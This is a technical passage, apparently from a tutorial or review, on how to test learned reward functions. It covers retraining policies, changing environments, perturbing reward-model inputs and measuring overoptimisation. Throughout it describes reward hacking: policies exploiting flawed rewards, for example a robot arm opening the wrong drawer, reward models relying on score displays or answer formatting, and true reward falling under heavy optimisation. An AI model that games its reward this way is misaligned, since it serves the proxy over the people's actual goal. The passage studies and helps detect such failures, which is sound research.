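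McKinney and colleagues suggest that reward learning is unlikely to fail only partially in small environments. Either the sampler finds the best policy for the current reward in every round, in which case a relearner finds it too, or it explores so little that reward learning fails completely. Someone who tests a method only in a small gridworld could therefore miss the problem that appeared in HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah is also a simple task, and McKinney and colleagues do not know whether the failures in Atari have the same cause.

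### How long to train the relearner

A reward can train a new policy successfully and later ruin it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which learns a correction to a flawed, human-written reward. In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current reward and collects comparisons between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy. It then lowers the reward for transitions that the current reward overrates, while changing the rest as little as possible.

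Because of McKinney and colleagues' results, the PBRR researchers trained newly initialised policies on the repaired rewards for three simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in motorway traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. The new policies did nearly as well as possible on all three with the same amount of training as in the repair process. Rewards repaired with PBRR may hold up better than the HalfCheetah rewards because the judge sees what a policy trained on the current reward does in every round, although the experiment does not isolate this cause.

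With further training, performance stayed steady in the traffic task, improved in the pandemic task, and eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. The averages cover only three random seeds per task, and simulated judges supplied all the comparisons.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise engineers to train a new policy for the same number of steps as in the repair process. This is sensible for someone who has to use the reward as it is, because it keeps the policy close to behaviour that the comparisons covered. But it does not correct the error in the reward, and the step count transfers poorly to another algorithm, which may reach the same point in half the time. A tester should train well past the original length and record the true return throughout. Reporting only the best return would hide the failure, because an engineer without the true reward would not know when to stop training.

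### Rewards that suit one learner

Training the relearner with the same algorithm and settings as the sampler keeps the comparison between them fair. However, it doesn't test whether the reward would work with a different learner, which is often the reason for wanting a reward.

Booth, Knox and colleagues studied this problem with hand-written rewards in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They call a reward overfitted to a learning context (an algorithm, its settings and an environment) if another reward does worse in that context but better across a wider range of contexts.

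The test environment is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

In one study, researchers trained four algorithms on each of 107 rewards written by reinforcement learning practitioners, then ranked the rewards by how well each algorithm did. All the rewards had the correct optimal policy in easy layouts of the grid. The rank correlations between pairs of algorithms ran from −0.08 to 0.25, so knowing which rewards worked best with one algorithm was almost no help in predicting which would work best with another. Changing only the discount factor or learning rate of a single algorithm, on a set of 5,196 rewards, gave rank correlations between 0.04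 and 0.12.

In the most extreme case, the DDQN algorithm accumulated 232,055 steps without hunger over the whole of training, while the A2C algorithm accumulated only 107 with the same reward. Booth and colleagues had picked this reward from many candidates because the gap was so large, and selecting that way tends to exaggerate a difference. When they repeated the test 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C, and the gap was still large and statistically significant.

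These scores count every step of training, so a slow learner gets a low score even if it ends up with the right policy. Some of the overfitting is therefore a difference in learning speed. In a retraining test, a single relearner's failure is weak evidence against the reward, and its success is weak evidence that the reward will work for other learners.

Thirty of the practitioners had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This suggests that overfitting arises when people adjust a reward to suit the algorithm they are using. Reward learning carries a similar risk because the sampler is the only learner that influences the reward's training data.

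A tester should first train the relearner with the sampler's algorithm, settings and network architecture, then try at least one different kind of algorithm and a different architecture. McKinney and colleagues mention a new architecture as a reason to reuse a reward, but their own relearners used the sampler's settings.

Rescaling a reward learned from comparisons doesn't change the policy's goal, but many algorithms are sensitive to the reward's scale. Ibarz and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to a standard deviation of 0.05 because other values made training unstable. A new algorithm may need a different scale, and a tester who doesn't adjust it could blame the reward for a failure caused by poor tuning.

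### How many rewards and how many relearners

Relearners trained on the same frozen reward share its errors, so they are not independent tests of the method that produced it. Suppose a tester learns R rewards and trains K relearners on each. The standard error of the average return is

√(σ_reward² / R + σ_relearner² / (R × K))

where σ_reward is the spread between rewards and σ_relearner is the spread between relearners on one reward. If both are 10 points, McKinney and colleagues' design of ten rewards with five relearners each gives a standard error of 3.5. Treating the 50 runs as independent would give 2.0, which is too confident. Training all 50 relearners on a single reward would give 10.1, because extra relearners do nothing to reduce the part of the error that comes from the spread between rewards.

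An engineer who plans to use one particular reward should train every relearner on that reward, since the spread between rewards no longer matters. The number of relearners needed depends on how rare a failure the engineer wants to catch. If a reward misleads one new policy in five, a test with five relearners will miss the problem about a third of the time, and it takes 14 to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

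Averages can also hide failures. In the two-room gridworld, relearners on a single reward network tended either to do well or to get almost nothing, and an average describes neither group. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated their comparisons of methods with nine seeds to check statistical significance, they reported the interquartile mean, which drops the two best and the two worst of nine runs. This stops a few odd runs from dominating the result, but it would also exclude two relearners that failed completely, so plotting every run is safer.

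### Finding the cause of a failure

When a relearner gets a low true return, the tester needs to know whether the reward or the training is to blame. The learned return helps to answer this, but its scale is arbitrary, so it needs a reference point. The sampler provides one. The tester scores both policies with the same frozen reward, from the same starting states, and reads off the likely cause:

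| Relearner's learned return | Relearner's true return | Likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least the sampler's | Low | The reward favours the wrong behaviour | Collect comparisons of that behaviour |
| Below the sampler's | Low | Training failed, or the reward is hard to learn from | Train longer, rescale or shape the reward, change algorithm |
| At least the sampler's | High | The reward works under these conditions | Change the environment, optimise harder |
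| Below the sampler's | High | The policy does the task in a way the reward undervalues | Train longer and see if the true return falls |

The robot that went to room C belongs in the first row because its learned return was 10.8, higher than the sampler's 9, but its true return was 0. The Atari collapses show the same pattern. A result in the second row does not show that the reward is sound, because a relearner that failed to find the sampler's behaviour might also have missed a delusion that better training would have found.

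Even the third row can be misleading if the true return is too coarse. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images. The policies all started from a pretrained one. Control policies had the same starting point, algorithm and budget, but trained on the simulator's own measure of whether the drawer was open.

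| Training signal | Change in success | Change in failures that open the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Simulator's measure | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

On a physical arm, the Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for the control policies and 8.3% before training. Most early failures involved little progress and scored low, while opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored much higher. Training therefore turned low-scoring failures into both successes and openings of the wrong drawer. The comparison with the control policies shows that the reward caused this change. A tester would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer openings without counting each kind of failure separately, because both training runs were successful by success rate alone.

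Once testers suspect that the reward is at fault, they can examine it directly. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) first made saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of an image affects the reward model's output. They used the maps to guess what the model might be using, then tested each guess with images they had altered by hand.

Michaud and colleagues trained one of their reward models on a gridworld in which an agent earns 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. The saliency map suggested that the model mainly used the image after each step, although the true reward also depends on where the goal was before the step. They hypothesized that the model output 1 whenever no goal was visible, which during training happened only when the agent was covering it. The model's output was close to 1 instead of 0 when they removed the goal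 from the image, and close to 0 instead of 1 when they added a second goal and put the agent on the first.

This rule is wrong, but it didn't always hurt the new policy. In a new version of the gridworld with two goals, the model gave a reward of about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 for everything else. Reaching a goal was still the best option, so policies trained on the learned reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one.

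In the Atari game Seaquest, the saliency maps showed that a reward model relied most on the score display, the shortcut that Ibarz and colleagues had blocked. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to be useful, and the model followed the ball instead. Michaud and colleagues then trained policies with and without the display, using reward models that had learned with it:

| Game | Score display | Return, true reward | Return, learned reward |
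|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 |

Removing the display made the learned Seaquest reward much noisier, and the return of the policy trained on it fell by 24%. This drop is not evidence that the learned reward stopped working without the shortcut, because the return of the policy trained on the true reward also fell, by 47%.

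Inspecting the learned reward reveals many errors that don't affect the trained policy, and it may miss the ones that do. It is most useful for working out which changes to the environment would make a harmless error harmful. For the goal-block reward, Michaud and colleagues describe adding an object that removes every goal from the grid when the agent touches it. A policy trained on the learned reward would head for that object, because the model gives 1 whenever no goal is in sight, and its true return would be 0. Training more policies in the original gridworld would not reveal this problem, because the object isn't there.

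## Training a new policy in a changed environment

To catch an error like this one, the tester has to change the environment and then train the new policy there.

### The protocol

1. Learn the reward in one environment and freeze it.
2. Change one feature of the environment: the dynamics, the agent's body, the layout or the starting states.
3. Train a relearner in the changed environment on the frozen reward.
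4. Train a control policy there on the true reward.
5. Run the old policy there without further training.

The true returns of the three policies show how much of the possible improvement the learned reward delivers:

share = (relearner's return − old policy's return) / (control's return − old policy's return)

A share of 1 means the learned reward was as useful as the true one, and a share of 0 means the new policy did no better than the old one. If the old policy already does as well as the control, the change in the environment was too small to test the reward.

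The tester should also use the learned reward to train a new policy from scratch in the original environment, with the same seeds and controls as in any retraining test. Otherwise, a reward that can't train a new policy even in the original environment would look like one that fails only after a change.

The task itself must stay the same. Locking room A doesn't alter the delivery robot's task, because the user still prefers B to C. But if the user turns room B into a storeroom and no longer wants deliveries there, the true reward has changed. A learned reward that still favours B is then out of date, and collecting more data before the change could not have prevented that.

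### A reward that only copies the expert

Three states, L, M and G, lie in a row. The agent presses "left" or "right" to move one state in that direction. Pressing "left" in L has no effect, and the agent can never leave G. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends in G and no reward elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, the best possible return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 from G, 0.9 × 10 = 9 from M and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 from L.

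The advantage of an action is the return the agent gains or loses by taking it once instead of the best action:

A(s, a) = R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the best possible return from state s. Pressing "right" has an advantage of 0 in every state. Pressing "left" has an advantage of 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71 in M and 0.9 × 8.1 − 8.1 = −0.81 in L.

Suppose a method learns these advantages as its reward. A new policy trained on that reward in the same environment will press "right" and reach G from any starting state, so the reward passes the retraining test.

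If the effects of the two buttons are swapped, pressing "right" from M leads to L and then keeps the agent there, for a learned return of 0. Pressing "left" would reach G, but the learned reward penalizes it by 1.71. The best policy for the learned reward therefore keeps pressing "right" and never reaches G, so its true return from M is 0 instead of 9. The old policy would do the same, so the share is 0.

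The reward fails because it assigns values to buttons. If it assigned the same values to moves, they would be ordinary potential shaping and would still work after the swap.

| Learned reward | True return from M, original buttons | True return from M, swapped buttons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in G, 0 elsewhere | 9 | 9 |
| Advantage of each button | 9 | 0 |
| Advantage of each move, such as −1.71 for M to L | 9 | 9 |

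Fu and colleagues show that when an adversarial method learns a reward that depends on the state and action, the reward converges, in the ideal case, to the expert's advantages. By then the classifier can no longer distinguish the sampler from the expert, and the reward encodes only how likely the expert was to take each action.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

AIRL tries to avoid this by splitting the learned function into two parts:

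f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The second part, h, can absorb the shaping. After training, the engineer discards h and keeps only g. In the example, ignoring the bonus for randomness and any added constants, g would be 0 in L, 0 in M and 1 in G, and h would be 8.1, 9 and 10 in those states.

Fu and colleagues give a theorem to justify this design. It has four conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the current state.
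- The learned reward also depends only on the current state.
- The learned reward gives the same best policy as the true one in the training environment, for an agent that also earns a bonus for randomness.
- The dynamics link every state to every other. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both of them in one step from some third state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

Their conclusion is that the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant, and so gives the right policy under any dynamics.

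Two rewards with the same best policy in the training environment can differ only by γ × (average f(s′)) − f(s), for some function f of the state. If both rewards ignore the action, this difference can't depend on the action either, so f must have the same value in every state the agent can reach in one step from s. Applying this equality across linked states shows that f is constant everywhere.

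In the delivery robot's environment, nothing links the hallway to a room, because the dock leads only to the hallway and the hallway leads only to the rooms. Without that link, a learned reward could give an extra 20 for being in the hallway without affecting the robot's behaviour, because every route passes through the hallway exactly once. But if a software update lets the robot wait there, the reward for waiting forever adds up to 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200, and the robot stops making deliveries. Fu and colleagues suggest letting the agent stay where it is during training. If an expert could have waited in the hallway but didn't, that is evidence against the extra 20.

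The theorem also needs a qualification when the dynamics involve chance, because the *average* of f can then be the same for every action even though f varies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an environment that shows this, though they use it to make a different point. It has two states, and only the second gives a reward. Whatever the agent does, its next state is the first with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25.

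All four conditions hold, but the expert's choices have no effect, so it acts at random. The opposite of the true reward explains this behaviour perfectly. In a new environment where the agent can choose to leave the rewarded state, a policy trained on the opposite reward leaves whenever it can. If it always goes back on the next step, it collects 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.3 from the rewarded state, while a policy that stayed would collect 10.

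Fu and colleagues also say that, conversely, a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. The last row of the table above is a counterexample, so this claim can apply only to rewards that don't depend on the next state.

### The AIRL experiments

The first experiment by Fu and colleagues used random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the agent earned a reward of 1 for any action in one state. The state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward, and the state–action version recovered a shaped advantage. They then replaced the dynamics with new random ones. The best policy for the state-only reward was still optimal, while the policy for the state–action reward did only slightly better than random.

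The second experiment used PointMaze. The way around the wall was on the left during reward learning and on the right in the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward produced policies that consistently reached the goal. The state–action rewards encouraged new policies to take the old route, which the wall now blocked.

The third experiment changed the agent's body. The researchers learned a reward from demonstrations of the "ant", a simulated four-legged robot, running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The best solution for the damaged body was to turn around to face forwards and crawl with the hind legs, which none of the demonstrations showed.

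| Policy on the disabled ant | True return, average of 5 runs |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on the state-only AIRL reward | 130.3 |
| Old policy from an imitation method, no retraining | −58.8 |

The imitation method is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy against a classifier but doesn't produce a reusable reward. Its policy was close to optimal on the undamaged ant. The learned reward's share of the possible improvement is (130.3 + 58.8)/(315.5 + 58.8), or about 0.5, so the reward clearly captured more than the old behaviour.

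The state-only restriction also lowers the sampler's return in the original environment. On the undamaged running robot HalfCheetah, the sampler's return was 891.9 with a state-only reward and 1,839.8 with a state–action reward. An engineer who chose the reward with the higher sampler return would have rejected the state-only reward, which is the one that transfers.

### Why later studies disagree about AIRL

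Three later studies tested state-only AIRL rewards on one or both of the same tasks.

*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Yip and Boots, 2018) largely reproduced the original results. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) replaced the policy-training algorithm with one that reuses old experience. New policies trained on the resulting rewards solved the changed maze, though with very uneven results, and failed on the disabled ant. Gleave and colleagues used only the maze, where new policies trained on the reward did badly.

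| Study | Changed maze, AIRL reward | Changed maze, true reward | Disabled ant, AIRL reward | Disabled ant, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Reached the goal consistently | – | 130.3 | 315.5 |
| Qureshi and colleagues | −8.07 | −4.98 | 175.5 | 432.7 |
| Arnob | Reached the goal, high variance | −7.33 | Failed | 1,089 |
| Gleave and colleagues | −22.7 | −6.59 | – | – |

Gleave and colleagues' new policies failed in the original maze too, so the moved wall can't explain their poor result. They attribute the failure to the difference between the sampler's transitions and those of a policy that has just started training. They also found AIRL training slower and less stable than learning from comparisons.

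This doesn't conflict with the theorem, which describes a reward that is correct in every state, not only in those the sampler visits. Whether adversarial training gets close enough to such a reward probably depends on the implementation and on luck, and the studies differ in both.

Arnob's failure on the ant is harder to interpret. For the same action, the damaged joints produced 1/150 of the force that the healthy ones did, and Arnob suspects that the exact changes to the legs happened to suit the original method. Arnob also continued training the old policy instead of starting a new one, and notes that it explored little. In the maze, starting episodes from various states along an expert's path made the results better and more consistent, which suggests that some of the difficulty came from exploration rather than the reward.

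In the last column, the controls, which are policies trained on the true reward, scored between 315.5 and 1,089 on what is meant to be the same disabled ant. This is another problem, because a weaker control makes a learned reward look better. A score of 130.3 is 41% of the control's score in the original study but would be only 12% of the control's score in Arnob's.

### When the task includes a cost for actions

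Policies that Qureshi and colleagues trained on a state-only reward also reached only about 41% of the control's score on the damaged ant. The ants moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps. Qureshi and colleagues point out that the ant's true reward penalizes using too much force, which a state-only reward cannot express. The first condition of Fu and colleagues' theorem therefore did not hold for this task.

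The paper's method, EAIRL, lets the reward depend on the action again. It bases the shaping term on empowerment, which measures how much the agent's choice of action determines its next state. It also trains the sampler to seek states with high empowerment, so that it doesn't settle too early on a narrow copy of the expert's behaviour.

| Reward | Changed maze | Damaged ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −4.98 | 432.7 |
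| EAIRL, state and action | −7.01 | 348.4 |
| AIRL, state only | −8.07 | 175.5 |
| AIRL, state and action | −19.28 | 46.1 |

These are averages over five runs, with a standard deviation of 43 for EAIRL on the ant. The improvement over both versions of AIRL is therefore large, but EAIRL has no guarantee like the one for state-only rewards. Neither the moved wall nor the weakened legs reversed the effect of an action, so the experiment does not test an EAIRL reward after a swap like the one in the three-state example.

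### How the size and kind of change matter

A mild change to the environment can fail to reveal an error. In the three-state example, suppose each button has the opposite effect with probability p instead of always. The policy trained on the button advantages presses "right" whatever p is.

| Chance of the opposite effect | Best possible return from M | Return of the policy trained on the learned reward | Regret |
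|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 |

A tester who stopped at 0.25 would conclude that the reward was robust. The policy's return falls steadily between 0 and 0.5, but the best possible return falls just as much, so the drop isn't evidence against the reward. To tell a harder environment from a worse reward, a tester has to compare the policy with a control at the same setting. At exactly 0.5, both buttons do the same thing and every policy earns 7.1, so no reward could fail the test.

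The kind of change matters as much as its size. Starting the agent in L instead of M would not reveal the problem with the button advantages, because they are correct in every state under the original dynamics. The delivery robot's learned reward would still work if the buttons were swapped, but it fails once room A is locked. A tester who can test only a few changes should therefore try different kinds before several sizes of one kind.

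In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) learned rewards for five simulated robots from 10 expert trajectories each. They then added random noise to the robots' body mass, joint range or motor range, or to the ground friction, and trained new policies from scratch for a million steps in these changed environments.

They compared ordinary AIRL with two modifications. One is a smoothness penalty, which stops the reward from changing sharply between similar inputs. The other, their own, applies when several experts do the same task in different styles. It treats each expert's demonstrations as a separate dataset and penalises the reward for relying on features whose connection with expert behaviour varies between datasets. These are the true returns with noise of magnitude 0.2 in body mass:

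| Robot | Expert | AIRL | AIRL with smoothness penalty | AIRL with invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,168 | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2d | 3,565 | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,341 | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,774 | 4,452 | 1,788 | 5,108 |

The invariance penalty had no significant effect on the samplers during reward learning, so its benefit appeared only with retraining. The penalty helped across a wide range of changes in body mass for three of the five robots and did no harm for the other two.

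The size of this benefit is uncertain. The researchers chose the penalty strength for each robot based on which settings worked best, which an engineer without the true reward could not do. Results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 935 for the ant even with the penalty. The return of about zero for the walking robot Walker2d may have little to do with its mass, since AIRL rewards can fail to train a new policy even in an unchanged environment. A curve of return against the size of the change should therefore start at zero change.

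### What theory adds about choosing environments

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of environments if the policy that is best under it loses at most ε in true return in each one. Their definition and results are for agents that also earn a bonus for randomness.

Cao and colleagues count two environments as sufficiently different if their dynamics pass a yes-or-no algebraic test. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that passing this test isn't enough with a finite number of demonstrations. In their example, actions have no effect in the first environment, while in the second, a single action in one state changes the odds of the next state by a small amount β. The pair passes the test for any β above zero. But when β is tiny, the expert in the second environment also acts almost randomly, so the opposite of the true reward still fits both experts' behaviour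 almost perfectly.

Their alternative measures how different the two environments are. The rewards that explain one expert perfectly differ from each other only by shaping, and these differences have a direction that depends on the dynamics. Imagine two lines that cross at the true reward, one for each expert. Finite data widen each line into a band, and the learned reward lies somewhere in the overlap. If the lines cross at right angles, the overlap is small. If they are nearly parallel, it is long and thin and includes rewards far from the true one. With θ as the relevant angle between the two environments, the loss of true return in any new environment is at most

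ε̂ / (c × sin²(θ/2))

where ε̂ is the most that either expert falls short of optimal under the learned reward, and c is a constant that depends on the environments and the range of possible rewards. For small angles, halving the angle makes this bound four times as large.

For a reward learned from a single expert, the guarantee of transfer covers only similar environments. Its bound grows with the square of the sine of the largest angle between the old and new dynamics, which is small when the two are close. This result and the table of swapped buttons both suggest that passing a test with a small change gives little assurance about a large one.

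The bounds are too loose to give a tester useful numbers. With the usual entropy bonus, one factor in the two-expert bound is the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ). With four actions and γ = 0.9, that factor alone is 4¹², or about 17 million. But experiments in a windy gridworld support the qualitative prediction. The researchers learned rewards from one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind, then tested those rewards in a south wind and in still air with the actions shifted around. Transfer improved as the wind got stronger, because stronger winds made the two training environments more different.

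*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* divides the loss in a new environment into two parts. One part shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from differences between rewards that none of the training environments can reveal, so more demonstrations in those environments don't reduce it. The method estimates which available environment would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and collects the next demonstration there.

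The experiments used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations and was then tested for its worst loss over 1,000 environments not used in training. In one version, the ten training environments were about equally different from each other, and in the other, some were much more alike than others.

| Method | Worst loss × 100, evenly different environments | Worst loss × 100, unevenly different environments |
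|---|---|---|
| Reward learned in chosen environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward learned in each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Expert's actions copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

The bottom two rows show that a learned reward doesn't always transfer better than a policy. With demonstrations from only one environment, learning a reward and retraining gave a larger worst loss than copying the expert. Learning a reward did better only when the demonstrations came from several environments. When all ten training environments revealed the same information about the reward, every method did about equally well on them, so a test environment equivalent to the training one can't show whether learning a reward was worthwhile.

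The method also often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that the reachable squares are all worth the same. This helps in learning the reward, but retraining in the maze can't test the learned reward, because the control has no goal to reach either.

### Changed inputs for language models

A language model's dynamics can't change in this way, because choosing a token always appends it to the text. The prompts and the form of the answers can still change. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models still prefer the right answer after changes that shouldn't affect which answer is better.

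One test applies 28 transformations to comparisons from RewardBench. Some follow fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and the answers. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typing errors, paraphrases by a language model, or translation into Spanish and back five times. A third group targets one type of task, for example by renaming the variables in a program. Each transformation normally applies to both answers, so if it worsens the style, it does so for both. The test measures how much accuracy drops on the comparisons that the transformation affects.

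All ten leading reward models that Wu and colleagues tested lost accuracy, whether they were small or large and whether they output a score or wrote a verdict. Some did worse than guessing. The clearest case is in mathematics, where every correct solution in the original benchmark gives its final answer in a LaTeX box and every incorrect one gives it under a heading marked "Answer". When the researchers swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, because it had partly learned to recognise the box.

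Some transformations change the task. One adds the comment "bad" after each line of the correct program and "good" after each line of the incorrect one. The programs run as before, but a human judge might reasonably mark down code with misleading comments. Wu and colleagues also tested a milder version that adds "bad" to both programs. A drop in accuracy on that version is stronger evidence of a fault.

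To make reward models more robust, they trained one to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase.

| Category | Standard, original | Standard, transformed | Paraphrase-trained, original | Paraphrase-trained, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

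The paraphrase-trained model lost less accuracy than the standard model in every category, even though it had never trained on most of the transformations. In the safety category, however, it started from a lower score and was still less accurate than the standard model after the transformations. Because a smaller drop doesn't always mean better accuracy, testers should report accuracy before and after the transformations along with the difference.

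Results from different papers may also not be comparable. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) repeats the test on other reward models but uses GPT-4o for the paraphrases, while Wu and colleagues used Llama 3, so the transformed texts differ.

This test covers only existing answers, so Wu and colleagues also used their reward models to improve a language model's answers. In direct comparisons, answers improved with the paraphrase-trained reward model beat those improved with the standard one up to 59% of the time, although the paraphrase-trained model was less accurate in all four categories of the original benchmark.

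## Optimising harder to expose errors in the reward

A policy can also reach unfamiliar states in an unchanged environment if training optimises the learned reward hard enough. The true reward usually rises with the learned reward at first, but later it may level off or fall while the learned reward keeps rising. Researchers call training past that point overoptimisation and often explain it with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

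The earlier tests leave the amount of optimisation at whatever a standard training run delivers. This one varies it deliberately.

### Raising the pressure in steps

1. Freeze the learned reward, and choose a starting policy and an optimisation method.
2. Choose a series of optimisation levels, from none to well past the level planned for real use.
3. At each level, measure the average learned reward and the average true reward on the same prompts or starting states.
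4. Subtract the starting policy's average from each curve, so that both begin at zero, and put them on a common scale.
5. Plot the two curves together. Note where the true reward starts to lag behind the learned one, and where it peaks.

If the true reward lags behind the learned reward but still rises, further optimisation helps, though by less than the learned reward predicts. It is more serious if the true reward peaks and then falls, because optimising past the peak makes the policy worse at the task.

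The tester can optimise harder in best-of-n sampling by increasing n, and in reinforcement learning by training for longer or weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The tester can also use a more capable policy, such as one with a larger network or finer control over its actions.

Best-of-n is the easiest method to test because the same pool of answers can be used for every value of n. Suppose the pool for a prompt has N answers, sorted from the lowest learned reward to the highest. Best-of-n selects the answer in position i from a fraction C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n) of the possible sets of n answers, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With N = 4 and n = 2, it selects the top answer from three of the six possible pairs, the second from two and the third from one. Weighting the answers' true rewards by these fractions gives the average true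 reward for n = 2 without sampling more answers. The estimates get noisy as n approaches N, because at n = N they depend on a single answer per prompt.

The usual horizontal axis is the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

If an answer has a higher learned reward than a fraction u of the alternatives, best-of-n makes it n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning answers gives the formula. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a policy 5.9 nats from the starting policy, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives one 10 nats away. Each further nat needs about 2.7 times as many answers, so the compute required rises quickly.

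### The experiment that measured the curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurement of overoptimisation in language models. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each of these reward models, using best-of-n and PPO.

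In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas described the gain R in the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the optimisation method and the reward model. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly its curve then bends downwards. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their curves peaked later and higher. With reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size of reward model.

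The best-of-n formula is better supported than most fitted curves. The researchers chose it using results up to n = 1,000, then ran an experiment with n up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the results well. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives the researchers tried extrapolated worse.

Invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 show what the best-of-n formula implies:

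| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2 and falls to zero at d = 4. A tester who stopped at n = 16 would see only improvement, and one who stopped at n = 1,000 would see a 5% drop from the peak, which sampling noise could easily hide. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gain reaches zero at e (about 2.7) times the value of d at the peak, so it declines more gradually after the peak.

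These are averages over many prompts, and a single flaw can cause a much steeper fall. In the thousand-answer example, the worthless answer wins 6% of the time at n = 64 and 63% of the time at n = 1,000.

### Why the true reward falls

Random error in the learned reward explains a lag but not necessarily a fall. In the noise model that Wen and colleagues used, where the true reward and the independent noise are both normally distributed, the real share of any gain in the learned reward is

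(variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

The true reward stays the same share of the learned reward however high the learned reward goes, so the true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the falls in their curves have another explanation, or that the noise breaks the assumptions behind this result.

They attribute these errors mainly to how the reward model scores answers unlike those in its training data. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the model may have learned to keep raising the score as length increases. Optimisation then selects fuller answers when moderate but padded ones when heavy. On this account, α reflects how much of the early gain is real, and β how inaccurately the reward model scores unfamiliar answers.

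### Data, policy size and KL penalties

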